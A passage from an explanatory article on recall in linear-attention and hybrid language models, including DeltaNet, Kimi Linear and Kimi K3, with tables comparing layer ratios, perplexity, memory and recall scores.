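The matrix was therefore large enough, but ordinary training had not taught the model to use it, probably in part because this kind of recall rarely helps predict text. Only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare two-token sequence that had already appeared in the same text. However, training DeltaNet on copying alone cut its accuracy from 49.4% to 22.4% on text it had not already seen.

A milder method worked better. In the last fifth of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated some sentences within each text and gave extra weight to tokens that distant context helps to predict. Across four linear models, accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The models also matched a normally trained softmax model at completing rare sequences from far back in the text, but they became slightly worse at predicting text in general.

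### Hybrid models

Most recent large models with linear attention combine it with some ordinary attention layers. Yang and colleagues tested an early version, in which Gated DeltaNet layers alternate with *sliding-window* layers, which apply softmax attention to only the last 2,000 or so tokens. On six recall tasks, this hybrid averaged 39.0%, compared with 30.6% for Gated DeltaNet alone and 37.0% for a transformer. Adding Mamba2 layers raised the hybrid's score to 40.1%. But the tests cut every input to about 2,000 tokens, so the windows could cover all of it, and the results provide little evidence about recall over longer distances.

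Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, instead combined Kimi Delta Attention with layers that attend to the whole text. Their model has 48 billion parameters and uses three linear layers for each full one. Only a quarter of the layers need a growing store, which reduces the key-value cache by up to 75%. They chose the ratio by training smaller models and measuring perplexity on held-out text:

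| Linear to full layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | 5.77 |
| 1 : 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 : 1 | 5.65 |
| 7 : 1 | 5.70 |
| 15 : 1 | 5.82 |

The difference between 1:1 and 3:1 is tiny, so the main argument for 3:1 is that it saves memory without a measurable loss.

On RULER, a set of retrieval and related tests, the hybrid scored 84.3 at 128,000 tokens, compared with 81.3 for a model with only full attention and 80.5 for a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet. All three had the same training recipe. *Kimi Linear* also reports a version of the hybrid whose full-attention layers use rotary position encoding. It scored only 78.8, so the hybrid's lead depends on how it encodes position as well as on its linear layers. The hybrid also scored slightly below full attention on two of the other long-text tests.

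Sieberling and colleagues compared memory and recall in models with 400 million parameters. The needle tests ask for facts hidden in long texts:

| Model | Memory at 64,000 tokens (MB) | Recall tasks | Needle tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 805 | 41.6% | 48.2% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 6 | 26.2% | 21.7% |
| 3:1 hybrid | 206 | 43.7% | 51.5% |
| 3:1 hybrid, twice the key-value heads | 407 | 45.3% | 53.0% |
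| 3:1 hybrid, second key of width 4 | 220 | 44.5% | 56.3% |

Hybrids that used ordinary attention in a quarter of their layers closed the recall gap with the transformer and surpassed it. Their lead is harder to interpret, because the transformer's attention layers had position encoding and theirs did not. Among the hybrids, enlarging the matrices helped about as much as doubling the key-value heads and used far less memory.

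The same proportions now appear in much larger models. According to Raschka, Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of full attention. codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, describes the state of each linear head as one 128-by-128 matrix, the size in the running example. Raschka explains that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, keeps the 69 linear layers, but in the other 24 a learned component selects at most 2,048 positions for each query to attend to. Earlier tokens stay in storage, so the component can still select them for later queries. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with a 3:1 ratio. In preliminary tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention improved results on educational tasks and information extraction by 2 to 4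 percentage points.

The softmax layers seem to do most of the long-range retrieval. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that this retrieval depends disproportionately on a subset of them, and that recurrent layers can replace most of the others with little loss. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the linear layers also contribute by computing the query that softmax attention then uses to find the answer.

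Mixing the two kinds of layer does not solve every problem with recall. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that none of the hybrids it trained, in several proportions and arrangements, could reliably answer questions that require combining two facts. It also notes that accuracy alone cannot show whether a linear model fails when storing a fact or when reading it back.
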